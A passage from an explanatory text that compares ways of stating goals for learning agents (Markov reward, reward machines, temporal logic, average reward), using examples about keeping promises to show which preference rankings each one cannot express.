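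Limiting the memory seems a better restriction for these values. Jonas's two-state machine is much simpler than a full list of what he would do after each history, and it makes predictions about promises he hasn't yet made. A reward that copies his policy is as long as the policy itself. But how much memory to allow is still a matter of judgement, and a strict limit would exclude Velleman's view.

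### Comparing ways to state a goal

Subramani and colleagues found five ways of stating a goal that can each express a ranking of policies that none of the other four can. Three of the five are reward machines, linear temporal logic and average reward over an endless future. The other two are a reward with an added term for how the agent spreads its choices among actions, and a function applied to the expected total reward. The table illustrates some of their results with promises:

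| Way of stating a goal | A view it can't express |
|---|---|
| Markov reward | A promise to drive makes driving better than fishing |
| Reward machine | Any constant risk of breaking promises, however small, is as bad as always breaking them, and worse than no risk |
| Linear temporal logic | Keeping a promise is best, cancelling it with an apology is second best and breaking it is worst |
| Average reward over an endless future | Breaking a single promise at the start is worse than never breaking one |
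| Expected value of any function of the history | A 50 per cent chance of keeping a promise is enough, and a higher chance is no better |
| Any ranking of lotteries over histories | It is better to be someone who would refuse a bribe that nobody ever offers |

The reward machine fails because its discounted total changes only slightly when the policy changes slightly. If Jonas has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking his promise each week, he is certain to break one eventually, so the probability that he "always" keeps his promises drops from 1 to 0. A reward machine that deducts 1 for each broken promise, with a discount factor of 0.99, lowers the value of his policy by only 0.1. Linear temporal logic has the opposite weakness because its formulas are either true or false of a history. When outcomes are deterministic, it can sort policies into only two classes.

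Abel and Ho's 2026 survey adds more recent methods and notes which ones work with dynamic programming, a standard technique that finds a good policy by working backwards from later steps. One method describes goals as short programs that produce rewards. Another keeps a running total in the state, so an agent can aim to keep it within a certain range. The survey lists average reward as more expressive than Markov reward, but Subramani and colleagues prove that each can express rankings the other can't.

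Subramani and colleagues consider only policies that depend on the current state, and they leave open how hard the more expressive goals are to optimise. They also compare rankings within one environment at a time. This can't show what is distinctive about the hiker's goal, because a Markov reward can express that goal on any single mountain its designer has already mapped.
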